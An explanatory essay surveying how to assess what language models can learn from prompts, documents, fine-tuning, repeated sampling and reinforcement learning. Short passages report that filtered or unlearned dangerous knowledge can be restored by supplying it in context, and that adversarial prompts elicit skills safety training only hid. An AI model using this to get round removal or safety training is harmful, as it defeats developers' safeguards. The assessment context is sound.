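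The gains do not extend to every model or every kind of task. Qi and colleagues tried the practice-task method on four open models and found almost no improvement, though it used about sixteen times as many tokens as a plain prompt. Their own method lowered all four models' scores on tasks that required finding a pattern in data or running a simulation, although some of the drops were small enough to be due to chance. Stated rules may help little when the model has to discover the rule itself. On the same category of tasks, Zhong and colleagues' method raised GPT-5.1's score from 18.2% to 21.2%.

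### Learning a language from one book

A grammar book contains both rules and many examples, so testing a model with one can show which of the two it uses. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tests models on Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. The models received material from a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences. Each translation's score, from 0 to 100, measures its overlap with a reference translation. The best model scores were 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, while a person who had learned from the same material scored 51.6 and 57.0. Google reported in 2024 that its Gemini 1.5 model translated into Kalamang at a level similar to that person's.

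Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, tested whether a model could learn a language's grammar by reading about it, as these scores seemed to show. They separated the book's explanations from its example sentences and their translations, and found that almost all the improvement came from the examples. They also fine-tuned a conventional translation model on such examples and got comparable results without the explanations.

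A summary of the language's grammatical features helped models to judge whether sentences were grammatical and to label the parts of words. For translation, though, the models gained mainly from sentence pairs that they could match and reuse. A good translation score with the book in context is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the grammar.

### Isolated facts and systems of rules

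Assessors can usefully distinguish tasks by how much of a document the model has to apply correctly at once. An isolated fact settles a question by itself, and the question usually indicates which fact to look for. In a system of rules, one provision may decide whether another applies, and a correct answer has to respect provisions that the question never mentions. Supplying the document usually solves the problem of a missing fact, but it often leaves much of the difficulty of applying a system of rules.

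Results within CL-bench fit this distinction. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks that required finding and applying explicit legal provisions. Legal advice was harder because the model had to identify the parties, weigh evidence and reason from principles. Qwen 3 Max scored more than 25 percentage points lower on these tasks. Most models solved fewer than 15% of the tasks built on new mathematical systems.

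Context length complicates the comparison. For most models, the share of CL-bench tasks solved fell from about 25–35% with contexts under 4,000 tokens to 5–10% with contexts above 32,000. Relevant passages are harder to find in longer documents, but those documents also tend to contain more complicated systems. *CL-bench Life* found no strong link between length and success, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

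An assessor can use a third run to tell whether the model had trouble finding the rules or applying them. Someone who knows the document picks out every passage the answer depends on, and the assessor gives the model only those passages. If the model now succeeds, it had trouble finding the rules, and a better search or a list of requirements may help. If it still fails, it cannot apply the rules together, and more documents will not help.

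### Knowledge that developers removed

Some developers withhold information from models by filtering dangerous topics out of the training data or by trying to remove the knowledge afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on filtered text. The models lacked the targeted knowledge and regained little of it even after substantial further training on text about the dangerous topics. But they could still use the information when it appeared in the context, for example through a search tool.

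*UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) makes a related argument about removing knowledge from a trained model. If the model keeps its general ability to reason and follow explanations, a user can describe the missing knowledge in the prompt, and the model can then behave as if it had never lost it.

Filtering therefore limits a model on its own more than a system that can search the web or read uploaded files. How much ability the system regains probably depends on what is missing. A single fact is easy to restore, but the results on CL-bench suggest that documents would restore an entire field less completely. Assessors should test a filtered model with and without relevant documents, since a test without them measures only what remains in the weights.

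### How the failures look in a transcript

An assessor can detect a reversal failure by asking the question in both directions. For example, the model names Tom Cruise's mother in one conversation but does not recognise her name in another. A fine-tuned model may instead give a confident wrong answer, often a name from another fact it learned. If the model answers correctly when the statement is in the prompt, it can make the inference, and the problem lies in how training stored the fact.

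When a document contradicts what a model learned in training, the model may still answer from its training. This is easy to mistake for a reasoning error. Asking the same question without the document shows the cause, because the model gives the same answer.

When a model ignores a rule, the transcript usually still looks competent. In one CL-bench task, a user asked Gemini 3 Pro to plan an urgent drone delivery by calling a function that did not exist. The model correctly refused to use the function and offered an alternative. But the alternative left out the documented call for requesting airspace clearance, even though the model mentioned the related error code in its explanation. The model also didn't fill in the drone's number or the destination, both of which the user had supplied. The answer met two of four criteria.

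Refusals can also mislead assessors. Some models said they lacked enough information to do a task, although CL-bench supplies everything each task needs. An assessor who believed this would add more documents, when the models had failed to use the ones they already had.

Some failures have little to do with missing information. In one CL-bench task, GPT-5.2 had to use measurements of an electron's path to work out the angle at which the electron entered a magnetic field. It correctly calculated 27.0 degrees, but did not justify its assumption about the field's direction or state the units of the position data. CL-bench counted the task as unsolved, although the answer would have been enough for a user who needed only the angle.

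## When the skill itself is missing

A model may have every fact it needs and room to write out its working, and still fail because it does not know how to do the task. The usual remedy is to put a few solved examples in the prompt. This can work very well, as it did for GPT-3 on word puzzles, but Brown and colleagues could not tell whether the examples taught GPT-3 the puzzles or only showed it which existing skills to use.

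If examples in a prompt can teach a model new skills, a gap that an assessor finds in testing may close when a user writes a better prompt. But no prompt will supply a missing skill if examples only point to skills the model learned in training.

### Examples as evidence about the task

In one theory, a model's training text is a mixture of many tasks. A web page may be a translation, a list of film reviews with ratings or a set of solved exercises, often with no label. The model has to infer the kind of page from its opening lines to predict the rest well. Examples in a prompt give it the same kind of evidence about which task to do.

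Bayes' rule describes the inference. Let φ be a task, P(φ) its share of the training text, and P_φ(prompt) the probability of the prompt's text if φ is the task at hand:

P(φ | prompt) = P(φ) · P_φ(prompt) ÷ Σ P(φ′) · P_φ′(prompt)

The sum runs over all the tasks φ′ in the training text. The left-hand side, called the posterior, is the probability of φ given the prompt. The model's prediction is an average of the predictions it would make for each task, weighted by the posterior.

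Suppose only two tasks fit a prompt, and task A is 99 times as common in the training text as task B. If each example in the prompt is ten times as probable under B as under A, the posterior probability of B is about 9% after one example, 50% after two and 91% after three. The user sees rapid improvement, although the model could do task B all along. A task that never occurred in training has a prior of zero, so its posterior stays at zero however many examples the prompt contains.

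Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, turned this account into a guarantee. They proved that a frozen model can get within any chosen distance ε of the lowest possible error rate, with any chosen probability 1 − δ. The number of examples it needs, both in pretraining and in the prompt, grows only polynomially with 1/ε and 1/δ. The proof works because the prompt's probability under a wrong task, relative to its probability under the right one, shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. It shrinks faster the more the tasks differ.

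The guarantee assumes that every task makes up at least a minimum share of the pretraining text and that the tasks are different enough to tell apart. It also assumes that passages on either side of a separator, such as a line break, are nearly independent. No token can have a probability close to zero, and the right answer must be clearly more probable than the alternatives.

Wies and colleagues' proof still holds when the examples have randomly flipped answers. A model can infer a rating task from a list of film reviews even when the ratings are wrong. They cite experiments on real language models in which random answers barely reduced performance, and others in which irrelevant text that imitated the task's form helped about as much as genuine examples. They conclude that in-context learning is "more about identifying the task than about learning it", at least in their setting.

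But the theorem assumes that the task was part of pretraining, so it cannot show that other tasks are out of reach. Wies and colleagues note that models have learned tasks in context even when those tasks were outside their pretraining data, and leave extending their theory to such tasks as an open question.

### New tasks after varied training

It is hard to establish what is missing from a language model's training data. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by training small transformers on numbers instead of text. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, w. Each example gave another list of eight numbers, x, and a result, y, calculated by multiplying each number in x by the matching number in w, summing the products and adding some random noise. After up to 16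 examples, the network had to predict y for a new x.

The training tasks came from a fixed pool, and the researchers varied the pool's size. They then compared the network with two ideal methods. The first is the Bayesian method for someone who believes that only the tasks in the pool exist. It estimates w as a weighted average of the pool's lists:

ŵ = Σ πᵢ wᵢ, where πᵢ is proportional to exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

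Here Eᵢ is the sum of the squared errors that list wᵢ would make on the examples, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The weights πᵢ are the posterior probabilities from Bayes' rule when every task in the pool is equally likely at the start. The second method, ridge regression, ignores the pool and fits w directly to the examples, with a slight pull towards zero. It works equally well on new tasks.

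With a pool of up to about 64 tasks, the network behaved like the pool-based method. It did very well on tasks from the pool and badly on new ones. As the pool grew, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More training on the same pool made the network more like the pool-based method just below this threshold, and more like ridge regression above it. With 32,768 tasks, it did as well as ridge regression even on tasks halfway between two members of the pool, where the pool-based method still failed.

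This is surprising because the training objective rewarded specialising in the pool. With 32,768 tasks, the network trained on about 3,900 separate sequences for each one, yet it learned a method with a higher training error than the pool-based method would have had. Poor memory for individual tasks does not explain this, since the network also outperformed a version of the pool-based method that the researchers had blurred by the best possible amount.

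The threshold varied between networks. It was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks for a smaller transformer, and a training penalty on large weights lowered it. When the researchers lengthened the hidden list to 16 and then 32 numbers, the threshold only roughly doubled each time, although the space of possible tasks grew exponentially.

The result refutes the strong claim that examples can only select among tasks from training. It is consistent with Bayes' rule, because ridge regression is the Bayesian method for someone who believes that any list of numbers is possible. The network made predictions as if its prior covered far more tasks than it had seen. But all the new tasks were linear regression, and training had included 128 million sequences of it. The network learned the method in training and used it to find eight new numbers from the examples.

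Raventós and colleagues are cautious about extending their results to language, since nobody knows how to divide web text into tasks or count them. They think the moderate threshold may mean that models can solve many language tasks unlike their training text. Below the threshold, they found that more data without more variety made the network worse at new tasks, so the amount of training text is a poor guide to how well a model will handle them.

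In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) also start from the Bayesian view. They treat the best prompt as the evidence that brings a trained network's predictions closest to the target task. They give theoretical criteria for when such a prompt can succeed completely, and identify limits that only a change to the weights can overcome. They support the theory with experiments on transformers and on LSTMs, an older kind of network.

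An assessor can find out what a prompt's examples contribute by changing their labels. Suppose the examples are 20 customer complaints, each labelled "urgent" or "routine". If the model sorts new complaints equally well when the labels are random, the examples only identified the task. The assessor can then label the complaints by an arbitrary rule, such as "urgent" if the text mentions a weekday and "routine" if it doesn't. A model that applies this rule to new complaints must have got it from the examples. But it may have needed only two skills it already had, recognising weekdays and sorting texts into two groups.

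### What a prefix can change inside the network

A second line of research examines how a prompt can affect the network's internal calculations. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) studies prefix-tuning, a more powerful method related to prompting. A network represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. An ordinary prompt can use only the vectors that belong to real tokens. A soft prompt can use any vectors, and an algorithm adjusts them until the output improves. Prefix-tuning inserts such vectors in front of the text at every layer. Every ordinary prompt has an equivalent prefix, so if no prefix can do something, no prompt can either.

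Petrov and colleagues began with a single attention operation. For position i in the text, attention computes a score s_ij for every position j and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) ÷ Σ exp(s_ir)

The sum runs over all positions r. The output t_i is the average of the vectors that the positions supply, weighted by these shares. A one-vector prefix adds one more term to the sum. If the prefix takes a share a_i of the attention, then the new shares A′_ij and the new output t′_i are:

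A′_ij = (1 − a_i) · A_ij

t′_i = a_i · v + (1 − a_i) · t_i

The vector v depends on the prefix but not on the text. Suppose three words receive 60%, 30% and 10% of the attention. Adding a prefix that takes 40% leaves them with 36%, 18% and 6%. Their proportions have not changed, and the output has only moved some way towards v. But fine-tuning can change the scores themselves and so make the third word the most important.

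A longer prefix can push the output in more directions. But in the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, attention spread across the prefix in almost the same way whatever the input, so the extra directions went largely unused. They suspect that each prefix vector has two competing functions, attracting attention and setting the direction of the push.

In one experiment, a small transformer with a single attention operation learned to sort ten digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Fine-tuning all its weights taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but it could no longer sort in ascending order. A learned prefix achieved 0% accuracy on descending order because it could not reverse the network's learned pattern of attending to the smallest digits first.

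Prefixes did much better when the network already had the required skills. Another network learned four tasks: sorting in each direction, adding one to every digit and adding two. Nothing in its input indicated which task to do, so it got each one right about a quarter of the time. A prefix raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%. With a prefix, a larger network with the same training reached 93% accuracy on a task it had not been trained on, sorting in ascending order and then adding one. But it reached only 1% on a task that required counting how often each digit occurred.

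A network of this kind can learn the counting task. Petrov and colleagues took a smaller network trained on the same four tasks and added a low-rank adaptation, a small trained correction to the weights, with exactly as many adjustable numbers as a prefix of 12 vectors. The network reached 92% accuracy with the correction and 0% with the prefix, so the prefix did not fail for lack of adjustable numbers.

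If these results carry over to large models, a dangerous skill that a prompt brings out was probably already in the weights. Petrov and colleagues draw this conclusion about adversarial prompts, which get models to do things that safety training was supposed to prevent. They argue that the training hid the unwanted skills without removing them.

### Why the one-layer result does not settle the matter

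*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that the fixed proportions hold only within one layer, because a prefix in a lower layer changes the input to the layers above. Petrov and colleagues make the same point and work out the effect on the next layer's attention scores. In a simplified network, the prefix can add terms that depend on either of the two positions being compared. It can also weaken the original comparison but, unlike fine-tuning, cannot replace that comparison with a different one.

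*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes substantially change attention patterns in real language models, and that longer prefixes change them more. The prefixes still performed badly, so the paper concludes that an inability to change attention does not explain their poor performance.

Petrov and colleagues' own counting experiment also suggests that fixed attention is only part of the explanation. They applied the successful correction only to the parts of the network that process each position separately, and left the attention weights unchanged. Like a prefix, the correction could affect attention only by changing what later layers received. It succeeded where the prefix failed, probably because its changes to each position's vector could depend more flexibly on the content.

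Models have also translated into Kalamang better than predicted. Petrov and colleagues expected in-context learning to fail at translation into a language the model had never seen, even with many translated sentences in the prompt. Google reported that Gemini 1.5 translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same material. Matching new sentences to known pairs may be one of the general skills that large models acquire in training. If so, translation into an unseen language would be a new combination of old skills, like sorting and adding one.

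It is hard to say in advance which tasks a model can do by combining skills it already has. A model that can sort in ascending order and copy a list backwards can sort in descending order by writing down the ascending list and then reversing it. This would look like a new skill to someone who did not know that the model could reverse a list. Petrov and colleagues suggest using prefixes as a test. If even an optimised prefix fails, the model probably lacks one of the necessary skills. The test requires access to the model's internals, so an outside assessor can run it only on open models.

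### Steering a specially built network to any function

In a follow-up, *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (2024), Petrov and colleagues proved that a prefix can steer some transformers with fixed weights to approximate any function from one sequence to another. This looks like the opposite of the earlier result.

The two results make different assumptions about the attention weights. The 2023 equations apply to any attention weights, including those a network learned for some other purpose. The 2024 theorem shows only that suitable weights exist. A mathematician can choose them so that the network never needs a new attention pattern and only the prefix changes from one function to another.

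In an example from the 2023 paper, a network has a vocabulary of three tokens, reads one and writes one. There are 27 possible rules from inputs to outputs. With a prompt of one ordinary token, a user can choose among at most three of them. One soft vector can select any of the 27, because it can list the right output for each input, and a suitably built network looks up the entry. But whoever writes that vector must already know all the answers. Qiu and colleagues' proof that prompting is Turing-complete has the same limitation, since the user has to supply the program.

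Soft vectors can produce more outputs from real models than ordinary tokens can. Petrov and colleagues tried all 32,000 ordinary tokens as one-token prompts for LLaMA-7B, an open language model, and got 24,426 different continuations. By varying a single soft vector, they got at least 46,812. But more possible outputs do not amount to more skills. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that a single-layer transformer with fixed weights cannot learn some small datasets through a soft prompt. In its example datasets, two examples share a token, and the prompt cannot control the outputs for that token independently.

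So an assessor can't use either theorem to determine whether a particular language model can learn a particular task from its prompt. The 2023 result covers one layer of any network, and the 2024 result covers all the layers, but of a network that nobody has obtained by training on text.

### A model that had never seen a computer program

A test of learning from examples is most convincing when the subject is certainly absent from the training data, as in a thought experiment about a model that never saw linear algebra. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, tried to create this situation for computer programming. They trained talkie, a model with 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. For comparison, they trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture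 and amount of computation on FineWeb, a collection of web text.

The programming test used HumanEval, a set of exercises that each describe a short Python function for the model to write. Levine and colleagues tested pairs of vintage and modern models at different scales. They put randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples, gave each model 100 attempts per exercise, and counted an exercise as solved if at least one attempt was right.

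The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, whose training text included code. The vintage models improved slowly but steadily with scale. All their correct solutions were either one-line programs, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to a program in the prompt.

The most impressive solution reversed a simple cipher. The exercise gave a function that encodes a message by shifting every letter five places along the alphabet, and asked for a function that decodes it. Talkie reproduced the encoding function but changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. A less generous explanation is that copying the nearest program and making small changes will sometimes produce the right answer in 100 attempts. Giving the model one attempt at each of a set of new exercises that require an inverse would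 help to decide between these explanations.

Talkie is a capable language model in some respects. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, scored models by the probabilities they gave to the available answers. On this measure, the base version of talkie came first in every category. Levine and colleagues found that it performed similarly to its twin on basic language and number tasks.

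Part of talkie's deficit in Python may, however, come from generally poorer training rather than missing knowledge of code. Its training text came from scanned pages, and scanning software makes many mistakes. In separate experiments, Levine and colleagues found that a model learned only 30% as efficiently from conventionally scanned text as from the same text transcribed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Talkie also trailed its twin on standard tests, even after the researchers removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930, although removing them roughly halved the gap.

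The prompt was also short. According to Hugging Face's *talkie 1930 13b base hf*, the model card for a converted copy, talkie can process only 2,048 tokens at once, which is enough for a few functions but not a textbook. A longer introduction to Python might have helped, but the model would have needed further training to process it all at once.

Another complication is that some later text got past the filters. Levine and colleagues used a classifier to remove documents that contained anachronistic phrases, but an earlier version of talkie with 7 billion weights had still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The 13-billion version learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. These leaks may have come from modern introductions to old books or from misdated documents.

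The leaks cast more doubt on talkie's successes than on its failures. If some code also leaked into the training data, it might partly explain a correct one-line program. But leaked code could only have helped, so it cannot explain why talkie failed at longer programs.

The slow improvement with scale does not show how well a much larger vintage model would do. Levine and colleagues hoped to release one at the level of GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, and estimated that they could collect enough historical text for one at the level of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. No larger successor seems to have appeared. *A Language Model from 1913*, published in June 2026, compares five families of models trained on historical text, of which talkie is the largest. In September, *Chronologic* was still testing the 13-billion-parameter version of talkie.

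### Changing talkie's weights

If examples in the prompt barely helped, further training might help more. *talkie-1930-coder*, a model card by the developer ricdomolm, describes a version of talkie fine-tuned on 100,000 trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an AI agent working on software problems. Its companion, *talkie-web-coder*, describes the modern twin after the same fine-tuning.

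The developer tested both on 446 problems from a version of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models try to fix reported bugs in real software projects. Each model used a simple scaffold and had one attempt per problem in each run.

| Fine-tuned model | Original training text | Problems solved in each run, out of 446 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930-coder | Before 1931 | 23, 18, 20, 23, 16 | 4.48% |
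| talkie-web-coder | Modern web text | 31, 23, 23 | 5.75% |

The 1930 model's roughly 20 successes are striking compared with the one-line programs it wrote from examples, because repairing a real project usually means finding the relevant file, understanding existing code and making a change that passes the project's tests. Changing the weights evidently gave the model some skill that a short prompt had not. Its earlier failures therefore did not show that a network pretrained on pre-1931 text is incapable of programming.

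The scores are too close and too low to show that the original training text hardly matters once a model has had enough fine-tuning. The gap between the averages is 1.27 percentage points, or about six problems. Two of the 1930 model's five runs and two of the twin's three each solved 23 problems. Most of the gap comes from the twin's other run, which solved 31, so the data are compatible with no difference. They are also compatible with a real advantage for the twin of two or three percentage points, which would be large relative to scores of around 5%.

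When both models fail about 95% of the problems, the benchmark is also a poor measure of how they differ. The twin may have learned far more about programming, but not enough to solve the next-easiest problems. A test with easier exercises could detect this. Running HumanEval on both models before and after fine-tuning would be a good start, since it would also measure the effects of prompting and fine-tuning on the same scale.

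A modern base model can do much better with similar training. *mini-coder* describes small models fine-tuned on 400,000 trajectories from the same collection of software problems, in the same scaffold. The smallest has 1.7 billion weights and scored 18.6% on another version of SWE-bench Verified, according to Featherless' *ricdomolm/mini-coder-1.7b*, a hosting company's description of the model. The comparison is rough, because this model had four times as many trajectories and the problems were not identical. But it suggests that talkie's twin was a weak programmer too, and that two stronger base models, one with code in its training text and one without, might have had a much larger gap between their scores.

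The talkie results also don't isolate the effect of changing the weights, because fine-tuning supplied far more material than the prompt did. The 400,000 mini-coder trajectories contain about 5.5 billion tokens. If talkie's 100,000 trajectories were of similar length, they contain about 1.4 billion tokens, more than half a million times what fits in its original context. The fine-tuned model could also read 32,768 tokens at once and use a scaffold to run commands. Feedback from running commands can help a model with an unfamiliar programming language even when its weights stay fixed.

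A fairer experiment would resemble the one Lampinen and colleagues did with documents. It would give the 1930 model the same Python functions either as examples in the prompt or as fine-tuning data, and test both versions on the same new exercises. If the two did equally badly with ten functions, and fine-tuning did better only with ten million, the shortage of examples would explain much of talkie's failure. If fine-tuning did better with ten, the weights would be the more likely limit.

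## When success is possible but unreliable

A model that fails a problem once may solve it on the next try, because sampling picks different tokens each time. Talkie wrote its few correct Python programs over 100 attempts at each exercise. An assessor who sees one failure therefore needs to know how often the model would succeed and whether anyone could tell the correct answers from the wrong ones.

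### Many attempts at one problem

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p in a single attempt. It fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, called pass@k, is therefore:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.02, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts (pass@100) is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Thirty-five attempts give a slightly better than even chance, and 228 give 99%. The attempts are independent if the model starts from the same prompt each time and cannot see its earlier answers.

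The formula holds for a single problem, but it can give the wrong answer when applied to a benchmark's average score. Suppose a model solves one problem with p = 0.04 and never solves another. Its average success rate is 0.02, but its average pass@100 is only 49%, because no number of attempts helps with the second problem. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solved problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would solve 96% of them. The measured success rates on each problem give 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Adding attempts by a second model, Gemma-7B, would help less than one might hope, because the two models' success rates had a correlation of 0.80.

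Assessors usually estimate pass@k by drawing n answers to each problem, with n larger than k, and counting the c correct ones. They then calculate what share of all possible groups of k answers contains at least one correct answer:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The estimates for each problem are averaged only at the end, which avoids the mistake above.

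### Recognising the right answer

A problem counts as solved under pass@k even if the user doesn't know which of the hundred answers is right. If the answers are formal proofs, a proof checker can find a correct one, and the user gets the full 87%. Diagnoses have no equivalent checker, so the user would still have to work out which of the hundred is right.

Majority voting, which picks the most common answer, needs no checker, but it works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. Iyengar reports that with enough samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, at least one was correct for 98% of the MATH problems, while majority voting stayed near 43%. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of repeated sampling, shows that for many problems, correct answers made up only a small fraction of 10,000 samples, so voting chose a wrong answer.

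Most checkers make mistakes, and Iyengar derives what they do to the gain. Let τ be the share of correct answers that the checker accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. One attempt produces an accepted, correct answer with probability a = τp, and an accepted answer of any kind with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). If the system submits a random accepted answer from N attempts, its chance of being right is:

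S_N = (a ÷ s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are correct, which does not change with more attempts. The second is the chance that the checker accepts at least one answer, which approaches 1 as N grows. The table applies the formula to a problem with p = 0.02 and a checker that accepts every correct answer.

| Share of wrong answers accepted | Success with 100 attempts | Success with unlimited attempts |
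|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 84% | 95% |
| 1% | 64% | 67% |
| 5% | 29% | 29% |

A checker that catches 95% of wrong answers still loses two-thirds of the gain here, because wrong answers outnumber correct ones by 49 to 1. The checker has to be better when correct answers are rarer.

Adding more judges does not always help. On MATH-500, a 500-problem version of the benchmark, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight language models that Iyengar used as judges. A majority vote reinforces whichever verdict most judges tend to give, even when it is wrong. Iyengar proves that voting lowers the ceiling exactly when it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. Real judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

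Software tests are usually more dependable than judges, but they check a program only on selected inputs, and *Large Language Monkeys* describes flaws in the tests of two coding benchmarks. If wrong answers have serious consequences, such flaws can make extra attempts harmful. In the scenario modeled in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), the expected value peaked after very few attempts. When the penalty for submitting a wrong program was ten times the value of a correct one, the best number of attempts was zero for almost all the models tested.

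Searching harder for answers that a checker scores highly carries a similar risk. Snell (2026), in *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time*, compared two ways of using a model that scores steps in a solution. One sampled complete answers and kept the best, while the other, beam search, kept the highest-scoring partial answers at every step. On easier questions, beam search got worse with more computation, which suggests it had begun to select partial answers that the model scored too highly.

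Snell also compared extra attempts and revisions by a small model with a single answer from a model about 14 times larger, at equal total computation. The small model generally did better on easy questions, and the larger one did better on hard ones, particularly when there were many requests to serve. This pattern would be expected if p is close to zero on the hard questions.

An assessor should report three numbers: the success rate of a single attempt, pass@k, and the success rate of the answer that the real checker selects. The last is the rate an ordinary user gets. For a dangerous task, pass@k may matter more, because an attacker who can test each result in the real world needs only one to work.

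### More reliable, or newly able?

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own repeated attempts. In the form now common for reasoning models, the model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the final answers, and a weight update makes the successful attempts more likely. If this raises p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, from 0.02 to 0.6, users save a great deal of computation, but the model could already solve the problem occasionally before training. If training raises p from zero, it has added an ability that no number of attempts by the earlier model would have produced.

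The algorithm itself gives a reason to expect mostly the former. GRPO, a widely used method, judges each attempt against the others in its group:

advantage of attempt i = (rᵢ − mean of r) ÷ (standard deviation of r + ε)

The reward rᵢ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if every attempt fails, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With p = 0.02 and eight attempts per group, 85% of groups contain no success.

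In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the idea by comparing pass@k for base and trained versions of several open models, with up to 32 billion weights, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

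A model can reach a correct number by bad reasoning, so lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the base model had at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The curves crossed in the same way in programming, where guessing is nearly impossible because an answer has to pass a set of tests.

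Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but causes it to lose some of the rarer ones. By contrast, fine-tuning on solutions written by a stronger model raised the whole pass@k curve above the base model's.

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reported the opposite of Yue and colleagues' finding after much longer training. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) says the clearest gains were on puzzles made of letters arranged in a grid, which the base model did poorly on. So Yue and colleagues might have found a limit of short training on familiar kinds of problem rather than of reinforcement learning itself.

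### Twenty released models

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, examined 20 released models with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights, including a successor to ProRL. Each had a base that already wrote long chains of thought. Yang gave each model eight attempts per problem, under several limits on the number of tokens, and divided the change in single-attempt accuracy into three parts:

- Finishing is the gain from giving an answer before the tokens run out.
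- Reliability is the gain from being right more often once finished.
- Reach is what the trained model scores on problems that the base finished eight times and got wrong every time, minus what the base scores on problems that the trained model failed in the same way.

The subtraction in the last part matters because eight attempts can miss a problem by chance, and they do so for both models.

An invented example illustrates the first two parts. Suppose the base model finishes 50% of its answers and gets 80% of those right, for a score of 40%. After training, it finishes 80% and gets 85% of those right, for a score of 68%. Finishing accounts for (0.80 − 0.50) × 0.85, or 25.5 points. Reliability accounts for 0.50 × (0.85 − 0.80), or 2.5 points. Most of the 28-point gain comes from finishing more answers in time, though it could be mistaken for better reasoning.

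Yang found much the same with real models under tight limits. At 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change on physics and mathematics problems. The base models recovered most of this when they had more tokens. Yang selected the problems on which the trained models had finished more often and scored higher at 4,000 tokens. At that limit, the trained models scored 68% on these problems and the base models scored 44%, but the base models scored 80% with 64,000 tokens. On problems selected the same way at 8,000 tokens, the trained models scored 65%, and the base models rose from 38% to 59% with more tokens.

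For 16 of the 20 models, the training limits already let the base model finish nearly every time. All 16 became more reliable on physics, by about 3 points on average, though they had trained almost entirely on mathematics. A language model that wasn't told which model wrote which solution examined a sample of such gains to find the step that made the difference. It found 26 decisive steps. The base models had also written all of these steps in their own attempts, but often failed to carry them through.

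Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four problem sets, and 0.3 points on average on the main physics set. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. After further attempts and a reading of the answers, five remained real gains in physics. The base model solved most of the others when given more attempts, and in some cases its answer had differed only in form.

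These results put a fairly low upper limit on what the 20 training runs added, but the definition of reach is strict. If the base never solved a problem but ran out of tokens in at least one of its eight attempts, Yang counted the gain as finishing or reliability rather than reach. Such problems made up about a tenth of the gain for most models and a third for those with tight training limits. Counting them as unsolved by the base would raise the reach of ProRL's successor to 6.7 points. That model trained for 3,000 steps and accounts for two of the five real gains, so longer training may still matter. Models with 7 billion weights or more also tended to show more reach than smaller ones, though part of the difference arose because the grader was strict about answer format.

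Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, took 29 GSM8K problems that a base model with 1.5 billion weights got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but got right after training. They then sampled the base model 64 times on each problem. It solved 23.5% of the problems with one attempt, 78% with eight, and all 29 with 64, so training had not made any of them newly solvable.

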